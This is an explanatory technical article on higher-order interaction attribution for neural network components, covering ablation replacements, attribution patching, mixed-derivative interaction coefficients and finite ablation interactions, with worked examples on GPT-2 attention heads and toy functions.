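# Higher-order interaction attribution for components of neural networks

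## Components, ablations and first-order attribution

Higher-order interaction attribution is a family of methods for measuring how the internal parts of a neural network combine to produce an output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does through its internal computations. Most methods in that field give each part one importance score, which is enough if each part contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. In real networks, one part's contribution often depends on the state of another, so interaction methods also score pairs and larger groups.

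### Components

A neural network computes its output in layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that each compute one number, called an activation, from the information at a single position. Many image models use convolution filters, small grids of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. Any such part is a component when an analyst treats it as one unit.

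Researchers choose which parts of a network to treat as components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe a network as a graph with components as nodes, and the choice of nodes sets how fine the attribution will be. A whole layer can be one node. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, used 2,306 convolution filters as components in one image classifier and 82,944 rows of weight matrices in another. The count also depends on the choice of component within a single network. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used for tests in much of this literature, has 144 components if each attention head is one, with 12 heads in each of 12 layers. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, instead treats each MLP neuron and each channel of a head as a component, which gives 46,080 in the same architecture.

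Researchers still disagree about which unit is best. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) notes that papers often leave their basic causal units undefined. Much research has turned from raw neurons to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are just as sparse a basis. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that a neuron with a harmless meaning could serve some other purpose when it fires together with a second neuron, an interaction that a better choice of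 unit would not rule out.

### Switches and an output metric

An experiment also needs a single number to measure its result. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The usual metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Nanda favours this difference in *Attribution Patching* because any part of the model that promotes names in general raises both logits equally, so its effect cancels out.

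Now number the components from 1 to $n$ and give each a switch $x_i$. Write $a_i$ for the activation that component $i$ computes in the current run and $r_i$ for a replacement value. Later layers then receive

$$x_i a_i + (1 - x_i)\, r_i .$$

At $x_i = 1$ the component works normally, at $x_i = 0$ the replacement is used instead, and values in between mix the two. The output metric becomes a function $F(x)$ of all the switches, and $F(1,\dots,1)$ is its value for the intact network. Even at $x_i = 1$, the component's output can change when an earlier component is switched off, because $a_i$ is then computed from the altered input.

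*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) puts switches of this kind, with values 0 and 1 only, on the attention heads of a translation model and of the language model BERT. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) also uses one variable per component, but that variable is 0 in the normal run and 1 at full replacement, so slopes in the two notations have opposite signs. It also adds a fixed shift to the activation instead of overwriting it. The two procedures agree for one component but may differ for two in sequence, because changing the first can already have moved the second's activation before the shift is added.

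### Choosing the replacement

Ablating a component means setting its switch to 0, which replaces its activation with $r_i$, so the result depends on the choice of $r_i$. Zero ablation sets $r_i$ to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average activation over a dataset. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for instance, averages over 20,000 samples and keeps a separate mean for each token position. Resample ablation sets $r_i$ to the component's activation on another input.

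Zero ablation and mean ablation can give quite different results. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on every input, and so carries no information about the input. Mean ablation leaves its output at 5 and has no effect. Zero ablation changes it to a value that later layers never received in training, which may severely damage the model's output. For this reason, Shah and colleagues warn that ablation doesn't remove a component from the computation but shifts its output to an unusual value.

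Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call replacing an activation with the mean slightly more principled than replacing it with zero, since zero has no special meaning as an activation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) relays the argument that both replacements take the network too far from activations that can actually occur. Using activations from a real second input reduces that problem, but exposes only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. On a pretrained network with 1.5 billion parameters, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) found a gap between the effect of such a replacement and the effect of zero ablation in all five of its test cases. It treats the two as different operations and doesn't use either to estimate the other. Changing the replacement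 therefore changes $F$, and can change every interaction coefficient computed from it.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from a carefully chosen second input. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find the components that handle the landmark, a researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component's activation with the saved one, lets the later layers recompute, and looks at how far the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" have moved. Whatever the two prompts share, such as the language and the fact that both concern a location, stays the same. In switch notation the measured effect is

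$$\Delta_i = F(1,\dots,\underset{i}{0},\dots,1) - F(1,\dots,1),$$

a finite difference, meaning one measured value minus another. This is the component's main effect from the intact model.

The researcher can also patch in the other direction, starting from the run on the second, "corrupted" prompt and inserting one activation from the normal run to see whether that component alone restores the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising and the first direction noising.

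Ablating components one at a time takes one forward pass, a complete run of the network from input to output, per component for every prompt. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, since each neuron at each position is a separate candidate. Running the model that many times is impractical.

Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced under that name, replaces the measurements with an estimate from the gradient. The gradient of $F$ is the list of its slopes, one per activation. Each slope is the rate at which $F$ rises when that activation increases by a tiny amount and later layers respond as usual. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also drives training, computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network. The estimate multiplies the slope by the distance that the patch would move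 the activation:

$$\hat\Delta_i = (r_i - a_i)\cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}.$$

If the activation is a list of numbers, the dot means multiplying entry by entry and summing. Two forward passes (one per prompt) and one backward pass give the estimates for every component. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, Nanda calculates that patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes, which makes it roughly 30,000 times faster.

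The same estimate can be written as a derivative with respect to the switch $x_i$. Changing $x_i$ from 1 to 0 moves the activation in a straight line from $a_i$ to $r_i$, so $\hat\Delta_i$ equals $-\partial F/\partial x_i$ at the intact model. Michel and colleagues had already used this derivative in 2019, with zero as the replacement and the training loss in place of $F$. They averaged its absolute value over data to decide which heads to delete, and noted that an earlier pruning method is equivalent.

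The saving reduces accuracy, because a slope describes a function only near the point where it is taken. Nanda found the estimate accurate for the outputs of single attention heads but inaccurate for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Later work has measured these errors and found ways to correct them.

### Adding the effects up

With a list of single effects in hand, the obvious way to predict the loss of a whole set $S$ of components is to sum them:

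$$F(\text{all of } S \text{ off}) \approx F(1,\dots,1) + \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i .$$

This additive assumption has some empirical support. Shah and colleagues fit one score per component to the results of many random ablations, then predict new ablations by adding scores. They concede that a sum is the wrong form for a network with many non-linear interactions, but their sums still predicted unseen ablations accurately on large vision and language models. However, they fitted the image-model scores on random sets of 5% or 10% of the components, and any given pair appears together in at most about one in a hundred such sets. Particular components could therefore interact strongly even if the sums predict random ablations well.

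The assumption can fail with only two components. Suppose the metric is 2 when the network answers correctly and 0 when it has no preference. In the third column of the table, either component alone is enough for the correct answer, and in the last column both are necessary.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $F$ if either suffices | $F$ if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
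| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When either component is sufficient, ablating component 1 or component 2 alone changes nothing. The additive prediction for ablating both is therefore a change of 0, but the actual change is −2. When both components are necessary, each single ablation produces a change of −2, so the additive prediction is −4, but the actual change is again −2.

Informally, the interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects. It is −2 in the first case and +2 in the second. Papers that report damage (the drop in the metric) instead of change have the opposite signs.

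A researcher who looked only at single ablations in the first case would conclude that neither component matters. But switching on either component alone from the bottom row raises the metric by 2. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about patching, where noising misses pairs in which either component suffices and denoising misses pairs in which both are necessary. The discrepancy is −2 from either starting point, since switching on both components from the bottom row raises the metric by 2, while their individual effects sum to 4.

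Component effects in real networks can be far from additive. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads contribute much of the signal for the correct name in the IOI task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the logit difference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Michel and colleagues had earlier found signs of non-additivity in a translation model. Only 8 of 96 heads in one part of the model had a statistically significant effect when removed alone, and half of those removals improved the translations. Yet performance fell sharply once they had pruned about 20% of the heads from the whole model. This is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 results because many small individual effects could add up to such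 a fall.

### Slopes, curvature and Taylor expansion

Derivatives describe how components interact when their switches change by small amounts. The first derivative of $F$ in a switch is its slope. Second derivatives measure how fast that slope changes, either as the same switch moves (the switch's own curvature) or as another switch moves (the mixed derivative). The mixed derivative in $x_1$ and $x_2$ is zero if the slope in $x_1$ is the same at every setting of $x_2$.

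A Taylor expansion predicts a function near a reference point from its derivatives at that point. It starts with the value there, adds each slope times the distance moved, then adds corrections for curvature, and can continue to third and higher derivatives. For two switches that move by $d_1$ and $d_2$, the expansion up to second order is

$$F \approx F_0 + g_1 d_1 + g_2 d_2 + \tfrac12 H_{11} d_1^2 + \tfrac12 H_{22} d_2^2 + H_{12}\, d_1 d_2,$$

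with $g$ for slopes and $H$ for second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the $g$ terms. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the curvature term for one component at a time, and note that patching several at once brings in cross terms like the last one.

The table of on/off values does not determine the metric at intermediate settings. Suppose that in the "either suffices" case the metric follows $F = 2(x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2)$, which matches all four rows. Around the intact model, this is $F = 2 - 2 d_1 d_2$. Both slopes are zero there, so attribution patching scores both components at zero, just as single ablations do. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) warns more generally that where the slope is close to zero, the score is small however much the activation matters. The mixed derivative is −2, which equals the discrepancy in the table.

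That agreement came from the choice of formula. The function $F = 2\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$ also matches all four rows, but it is constant at 2 near the intact model, so every derivative there is zero, including the mixed derivative. Ablating both components still produces a discrepancy of −2. Both numbers are correct, because the discrepancy describes a complete replacement of the components and the derivative describes a small disturbance to them.

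Interpreting an interaction coefficient therefore requires knowing its reference point, the size of the change and the replacement value. Estimating the coefficients is also hard because there are so many. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and Oskin's finer units form more than a billion, not counting triples. The hardest problem is deciding what a coefficient shows about a component. A coefficient of −2 is equally consistent with one component being a spare copy of the other and with two components that have unrelated jobs but happen to push the same logit towards a ceiling.

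## Interaction as a mixed derivative at a reference point

In the two-switch Taylor expansion, the number $H_{12}$ measured the interaction. The same idea extends to any group of components. Let $S$ be a set of $r$ components, and let $a$ be a reference point, meaning one particular setting of all the switches (with no subscript, unlike an activation $a_i$). The order-$r$ interaction coefficient of $S$ at $a$ is the mixed partial derivative

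$$I_S(a) = \left.\frac{\partial^{r} F(x)}{\prod_{j\in S}\partial x_j}\right|_{x=a}.$$

We compute it by differentiating $F$ once with respect to each switch in $S$ and evaluating the result at $a$. For one component, this gives the slope that attribution patching uses, and for two it gives $H_{12}$. For three, it gives the rate at which a pair's coefficient changes with the third switch.

*Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning* (Lerman, Venuto and colleagues, 2020) defines interaction between a network's input features by this formula. *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (Laatu, Bal and colleagues, 2026) writes it with an explicit reference point and applies it to a surrogate fitted to the network's responses. Its variables are also inputs, the particles in simulated collider jets, but the formula works equally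 well for switches on a network's internal parts.

Under an older statistical definition, from *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008), two variables interact if the square of their mixed derivative has a positive average over the data. If the mixed derivative is zero everywhere, $F$ is the sum of two functions, one that doesn't depend on the first variable and one that doesn't depend on the second. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) drops the average to describe a single point, and drops the square to keep the sign.

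A non-zero coefficient at one point proves that $F$ doesn't split in this way in any region around that point, but a coefficient of zero proves very little, as the function $2\min(1, x_1+x_2)$ showed. We also can't tell from $I_{\{1,2\}}$ which component depends on which, because the order of differentiation makes no difference for smooth functions.

### Its place in the Taylor expansion

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, sort the terms of a Taylor expansion by the variables they contain. With $d_j$ again for the distance that switch $j$ moves, terms in $d_1$ alone, of whatever power, form the independent effect of variable 1. Terms that contain $d_1$ and $d_2$ and nothing else form the interaction effect of that pair:

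$$I_{\{1,2\}}\,d_1 d_2 \;+\; \tfrac12\,\frac{\partial^3 F}{\partial x_1^2\,\partial x_2}\,d_1^2 d_2 \;+\; \tfrac12\,\frac{\partial^3 F}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2^2}\,d_1 d_2^2 \;+\; \cdots$$

The interaction coefficient gives only the first of these terms. Deng and colleagues prove that all the terms in the group sum to the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory. For two components, this dividend equals the interaction found by ablating them together.

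The leading term can be zero when the total interaction isn't. For example, if $F = x_1^2 x_2$ and both switches are off, the mixed derivative $2x_1$ is 0. Switching on either component alone does nothing, but switching on both raises the metric by 1, and this whole effect comes from the $d_1^2 d_2$ term.

Ablating a component from the intact model means $d_j = -1$, so the sign of an interaction's contribution to the change in the metric depends on how many components it involves. A coefficient of −2 contributes −2 for a pair, because the product of two −1s is positive, and +2 for a triple, because the product of three is negative.

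### Off-diagonal and diagonal terms

The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives. Its off-diagonal entries are the pair coefficients, and its diagonal entries give the curvature in each switch. For example, $x_1^2 + x_2$ has a diagonal entry of 2 and no interaction, while $x_1x_2$ has an interaction of 1 and zeros on the diagonal.

Diagonal curvature causes errors in attribution patching's estimate of a single ablation, while off-diagonal curvature makes the sum of single effects differ from the joint effect, even when each single effect is correct. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models with Marginal Attribution by Conditioning on Quantiles* (Merz, Richman and colleagues, 2021) separates the diagonal and off-diagonal terms of the expansion for a small network that predicts bicycle rentals. With all second-order terms included, the expansion closely matched the network's output across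 its range, but it differed substantially when the off-diagonal terms were removed.

A diagonal entry is usually called the component's own curvature, but it also depends on everything downstream of the component. Zhang and Wang compared this network-level curvature with the curvature of the neuron's activation function. The network-level curvature was 2 to 66 times larger across three model families, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04).

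### Components with many numbers

An attention head outputs a list of numbers at each position, 64 of them in GPT-2 small. Write $\delta_i = r_i - a_i$ for the change that full replacement makes to component $i$. Let $H_{ij}$ be the block of second derivatives of the metric with respect to shifts in the two activations, with a row for each entry of component $i$ and a column for each entry of component $j$. Lowering $x_i$ by a small amount moves the activation by that fraction of $\delta_i$. If both changes stay fixed, the chain rule gives

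$$\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} = (-\delta_i)^\top H_{ij}\,(-\delta_j) = \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j = \sum_{p,q} \delta_{i,p}\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial a_{i,p}\,\partial a_{j,q}}\,\delta_{j,q}.$$

For two heads at one position, this formula takes a weighted sum of 4,096 second derivatives. Positive and negative terms can cancel, so the coefficient can be zero even when the heads interact strongly along other directions.

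Lerman and colleagues use an asymmetric variant for image features. It weights only one side of the block by the activation, so the score of $i$ on $j$ can differ from the score of $j$ on $i$. They want this asymmetry because, in their driving example, the meaning of a yield sign depends on a passing car, but not vice versa.

The corresponding diagonal term, for a single component $i$, is $\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i$. The block $H_{ii}$ also has off-diagonal entries, which are mixed derivatives with respect to different coordinates of the same activation. Which effects count as interactions therefore depends on how the researcher divides the network into components. For example, merging the 12 heads of a GPT-2 small layer into one component makes the 66 pairwise interactions among them part of that component's diagonal term.

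The formula also requires the changes $\delta$ to stay fixed. That holds for two heads in the same layer, which run in parallel. It fails if component $i$ feeds component $j$, because switching $i$ off then alters $a_j$ and with it $\delta_j$. At the intact model, overwriting the activation then gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} = \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j - g_j \cdot J_{ji}\,\delta_i ,$$

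where $g_j$ is the gradient of the metric at component $j$ and the matrix $J_{ji}$ holds the slopes of $j$'s activation with respect to $i$'s. Suppose component 1 outputs 1, component 2 copies it, the metric is component 2's output, and both replacements are 0. Then $F = x_1x_2$ and the mixed derivative is 1, although every step is linear and $H_{12}$ is zero. A researcher who adds fixed shifts instead of overwriting would report 0 for the same pair.

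The same matrix form also describes full-sized changes if the Hessian is averaged suitably. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the interaction between a patched component and its bypass equals $\delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B$. The bypass is everything the input change affects through paths that avoid the component. Here $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are the changes in the component and the bypass, and $\bar H$ is the Hessian averaged over the parallelogram that the two changes span. A coefficient taken at one corner approximates the full effect well if the Hessian varies little across that parallelogram.

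On the IOI task, they also moved six GPT-2 small heads gradually towards their replacement values. The average interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as it would if the Hessian were constant. This gives some support to the local coefficient, but only along each head's own direction, because the bypass was always applied in full.

### A worked example

Take $F = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, which is the earlier "either suffices" formula without its factor of 2. The slope in $x_1$ is $1 - x_2$, and the slope in $x_2$ is $1 - x_1$.

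| Reference point | $F$ | Main effect of each component | Interaction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), both on | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 0), both off | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The main effects depend on the starting point, as they did in the earlier table, but the interaction doesn't. When component 2 is turned on, the main effect of component 1 falls from 1 to 0, and this change of −1 is the interaction.

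The coefficient is constant here because $F$ has only two switches and is linear in each, so differentiating $1 - x_2$ with respect to $x_2$ gives −1. The coefficient can vary if a third component controls the overlap. In $F = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2x_3$, for example, the pair coefficient is $-x_3$, which is −1 with the third component on and 0 with it off. It can also vary if the response to a single switch is curved, as in $F = x_1^2x_2$, where the coefficient is $2x_1$ and changes with $x_1$. Real networks have many components and curved responses, so their coefficients generally vary from point to point.

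### The scale of the output

The coefficient may depend more on the output metric than on the network. Suppose a network chooses between two answers and gives the right one probability $p$, so that its log-odds are $L = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If $L = 2x_1 + 2x_2 - 2$, each component adds 2 to the log-odds whatever the other does, and the two don't interact in $L$. But they do interact in $p$. Using the formula in Norton, Wang and Ai's *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, the mixed derivative of $p$ is $4\,p(1-p)(1-2p)$, which is nonzero except at $p = 1/2$.

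| Switches on | $L$ | $p$ | Mixed derivative of $L$ | Mixed derivative of $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −2 | 0.12 | 0 | +0.32 |
| one | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 2 | 0.88 | 0 | −0.32 |

When effects are measured in probability, the components seem to reinforce each other in the ablated network and to duplicate each other in the intact one. Both patterns come entirely from the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds to probability, which steepens up to $p = 0.5$ and then flattens. With complete ablations, the joint effect on the probability is exactly the sum of the single effects in this example, because the steepening and the flattening cancel.

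For any smooth rescaling $\phi$ of the metric, the chain rule separates the two sources:

$$\frac{\partial^2 \phi(F)}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2} = \phi'(F)\, I_{\{1,2\}} + \phi''(F)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_1}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_2}.$$

The second term comes from the scale, and it disappears if either slope is zero. In the worked example both slopes are zero at the intact network, so no smooth rescaling with a positive slope can remove the −1 or change its sign. The choice of metric most affects the coefficients of pairs in which both components have large individual slopes.

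Statisticians met this problem long before neural networks. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. They cite a study of lung cancer in which asbestos exposure alone multiplied the risk by 10.2, smoking alone by 21.7, and both together by 43.1. Adding the excess risks predicts 30.9 for the combination, and multiplying the risks predicts 221.3. The observed 43.1 is higher than the additive prediction, though the excess is not statistically significant, and much lower than the multiplicative prediction.

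An interaction that reverses the direction of an effect isn't removable. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found such a reversal in GPT-2 small, where one backup head lowers the average logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but raises it by 0.24 once the main name-moving heads are ablated. No increasing transformation of those averages can make the effects additive. Still, Berrington de González and Cox advise against counting only reversals, since that would discard many interactions of practical interest.

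The best response to this worry is to choose a metric and state the reason for it before computing anything. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) asked psychologists who measured response probabilities to specify how probability maps onto the mental quantity they cared about. Merz and colleagues differentiate the log-odds so that the final S-curve doesn't distort their results. Norton and colleagues differentiate the probability because it is the outcome of interest in their field.

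The logit difference is better suited to questions about mechanism. It equals the log-odds between the two candidate tokens, and a transformer computes its logits by applying a linear map to the final, normalised residual stream. An interaction in the logit difference therefore can't come from the conversion to probabilities.

### The coordinates of a component

Changing the units of a switch rescales the coefficient. If $x_1 = c\,z_1$ with $c \neq 0$, the mixed derivative in $z_1$ and $x_2$ is $c$ times the one in $x_1$ and $x_2$, so it is zero exactly when the original is zero.

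Although every switch runs from 0 to 1, its scale still depends on the length of $\delta_i$. A head whose replacement lies far from its normal activation gets larger coefficients than one whose replacement lies close, even if the second derivatives are the same. Ranking pairs by coefficient therefore partly ranks them by how far the replacements lie from the normal activations. Merz and colleagues handle the equivalent problem for input features by scaling each to unit variance, which makes the derivatives comparable. But scaling can't correct for a change in the replacement's direction, so changing from zero ablation to mean ablation can make a zero coefficient non-zero.

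A nonlinear change of coordinate does more. Let $x_1 = h(z_1)$. The off-diagonal entry gains a factor $h'(z_1)$, so it is still zero exactly where it was zero before, as long as $h'$ isn't. The diagonal entry becomes

$$h'(z_1)^2\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_1^2} + h''(z_1)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_1},$$

and the second part can create curvature from nothing. With $F = x_1$ and $x_1 = z_1^2$, the second derivative goes from 0 to 2. Whether two components interact at a point is therefore a sturdier fact than how curved the response to either of them is.

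Coordinates that mix components pose the more serious challenge. The function $x_1x_2$ has an interaction of 1, but written in terms of the sum $u = x_1 + x_2$ and the difference $v = x_1 - x_2$, it becomes $(u^2 - v^2)/4$, which has no interaction between $u$ and $v$. Berrington de González and Cox note that interaction is absent near a peak or trough only if the surface's principal axes line up with the chosen coordinates, and that there is generally no reason to expect this. They suggest that in such cases it may be best to stop describing the surface in terms of main effects and interactions. Interpretability researchers face the same difficulty, since they disagree about whether neurons or sparse autoencoder features are the right units.

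Switch axes can be defended because they correspond to interventions. Moving along $x_1$ means replacing only one head, while moving along $u$ means replacing both together, which is a different experiment. The coefficient describes a network together with a list of components, so it is arbitrary if a researcher has no reason to prefer that list.

### Networks made of straight pieces

Many image networks use the ReLU activation function, $\max(0, z)$. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and its output is a linear function within each one. The second derivatives with respect to its inputs or to the activations in one layer are therefore zero except on the boundaries between regions. Hessian-based methods consequently detect no interaction in such a network, as *Explaining Explanations* (2020) points out.

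Components can interact even when their mixed derivative at the reference point is zero. The function $F = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 with both components on and 0 otherwise, so both are necessary. At the intact setting, each slope is 1 and the mixed derivative is 0. The second-order expansion therefore predicts that ablating both components will change $F$ by −2, but the actual change is −1. $F$ bends only along the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, and its second derivatives are zero everywhere else. As Torop and colleagues note, averaging the Hessian over many nearby points doesn't help, because it is zero at each of them.

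Some classifiers with ReLUs have non-zero second derivatives because researchers differentiate the final softmax probabilities. Lerman and colleagues rely on this for classification, and replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth function, for regression. But if the logits are piecewise linear, their mixed derivatives are zero, so only the scale term of the chain rule is left, and any local interaction in the probabilities comes from the softmax.

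*Explaining Explanations* replaces each ReLU in a trained network with SoftPlus, a smooth curve that approximates it, and cites a proof that outputs and first-order attributions barely change. That is weaker support than it sounds, since two functions can nearly coincide in height and slope and still differ greatly in curvature. Torop and colleagues smooth the network's output instead. They average the function over Gaussian noise around the point and take the Hessian of the average. With noise $\varepsilon$ of variance $\sigma^2$ in each variable, a result known as Stein's lemma, which they extend to ReLU networks, gives the mixed derivative from ordinary gradients:

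$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\sigma^2}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_2}(x+\varepsilon)\right].$$

We can estimate the interaction by perturbing the point many times with noise and checking whether the slope in $x_2$ tends to be higher when the noise raises $x_1$.

They tested both kinds of smoothing on a toy network trained to memorise a function with a different interaction in each quadrant (5, 3, 12 and −10, which average 2.5). At the centre, their estimate stayed near 2.5 for all but the smallest noise levels. SoftPlus reached 2.5 only for a narrow range of values of its smoothing parameter.

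A smoothed coefficient still depends on the amount of smoothing. For $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at the intact setting, it is practically 0 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, about 0.06 at 0.3, 0.21 at 0.5 and 0.13 at 2. These are coefficients of a blurred copy of the network, so researchers should report the standard deviation as part of the reference point and match it to the size of change that their question concerns. A researcher interested in complete ablation can measure finite differences instead.

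The problem is less severe in language models. Zhang and Wang point out that GELU, the similar SiLU and the softmax in attention are all smooth, so the Hessian exists and is generally not zero. But smoothness doesn't guarantee a useful coefficient. A smooth function with a sharp bend some distance from the reference point is nearly straight at that point, so its mixed derivative there is nearly zero for the same reason as in a ReLU network.

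Even a ReLU network can have a non-zero mixed derivative with respect to the switches if one component feeds another. The term $\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$ is zero inside a linear region, but $g_j \cdot J_{ji}\,\delta_i$ can be non-zero without curvature.

### Three components at once

Pair coefficients at a single point can't settle whether three components work as a unit. Laatu and colleagues make this argument about graphs of pairwise links, in which a triangle of strong links may come from one irreducible three-way effect or from three separate pairwise ones. Compare two metrics:

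$$F_A = x_1x_2x_3, \qquad F_B = x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3 + 1.$$

At the intact model, $F_A$ and $F_B$ both equal 1, and for each function all slopes and all three pair coefficients are also 1. They differ only in the third-order coefficient, which is 1 for $F_A$ and 0 for $F_B$.

| Components ablated | $F_A$ | $F_B$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| any one | 0 | 0 |
| any two | 0 | 0 |
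| all three | 0 | 1 |

Every single and double ablation gives the same result too, because the metrics differ by $(x_1-1)(x_2-1)(x_3-1)$, which is zero unless all three switches have moved away from 1. The triple is irreducible in $F_A$, meaning that no sum of functions that each depend on only two switches can reproduce $F_A$. Friedman and Popescu state the general rule that if the third mixed derivative is zero everywhere, $F$ is a sum of three functions, each of which ignores one of the three variables.

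Testing every triple takes a lot of computation, since the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 487,344 of them. Lerman and colleagues reduce the work by using the rule that a triple can interact only if all three of its pairs do, so they build higher-order candidates from the strongest lower-order interactions. The rule holds if "interact" means that the mixed derivative is non-zero somewhere, but it can fail when the derivatives are taken at a single point. For example, with all switches off, $x_1x_2x_3$ has pair coefficients of 0 and a triple coefficient of 1, so a search that keeps only strong pairs would miss the triple. At the intact model, the pair coefficients are 1, so the search would keep it.

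The choice of metric can distort triples even more than pairs. Rescaling $F$ by $\phi$ adds two kinds of terms to the third derivative: $\phi''$ times each pair coefficient times the remaining slope, and $\phi'''$ times the product of all three slopes. A network whose log-odds contain only pair effects will therefore usually show triples in its probabilities. Rescaling can also hide a triple. If every switch is above zero, the logarithm of $x_1x_2x_3$ is $\log x_1 + \log x_2 + \log x_3$, which has no interaction of any order.

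The triple interaction disappears only under partial ablations, because the logarithm is undefined once a switch reaches zero. No increasing rescaling can remove it from the on/off results for $F_A$, where seven of the eight settings share one value and the intact network has a higher one. Any increasing rescaling preserves that pattern, and no sum of pairwise functions can produce it.

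## Interaction measured by ablating components together

A mixed derivative describes how two components combine when their switches move a little, but most experiments switch components off completely. For a pair, the matching measure is the finite interaction:

$$D_{12} = F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0).$$

This is the discrepancy of −2 or +2 from the earlier on/off tables. Regrouping the terms makes it easier to interpret:

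$$D_{12} = \big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big] - \big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big].$$

The first bracket is what component 1 adds to the metric while component 2 is on, and the second is what it adds while component 2 is off. Swapping the two components gives the same number. Measuring the interaction takes four runs of the network and no gradients, so the method also works for metrics such as accuracy, which change in jumps.

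### An average of mixed derivatives

If $F$ is smooth, we can integrate its mixed derivative over $x_1$ and then over $x_2$:

$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\,dx_1\,dx_2 = \int_0^1 \left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_2}(1,x_2) - \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_2}(0,x_2)\right] dx_2 = D_{12}.$$

The square of settings between (0,0) and (1,1) has area 1, so the integral on the left is the average interaction coefficient over every mixture of normal and replaced activations. The finite interaction equals this average. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' result about an averaged Hessian is the same identity, with a component and its bypass as the two switches.

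A coefficient computed at the intact model estimates this average from only one corner of the square, so it can be much too high or much too low.

| Mixed derivative | $\tanh(3(x_1+x_2))$ | $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$ | probability with log-odds $2x_1+2x_2-2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| at (1, 1), intact | −0.00044 | 0 | −0.32 |
| at (½, ½) | −0.18 | undefined | 0 |
| at (0, 0), both ablated | 0 | 0 | +0.32 |
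| finite interaction | −0.99 | 1 | 0 |

The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Either component alone brings the metric to 0.995, so the second adds only 0.005. Nearly all of the interaction comes from the region where the curve bends, and the mixed derivative reaches −6.9 there, near the line $x_1 + x_2 = 0.22$. The intact model lies far out on the plateau, where the mixed derivative and both first derivatives are nearly zero. Neither attribution patching nor the local interaction coefficient would therefore reveal that at least one of these components must be present to keep the metric high.

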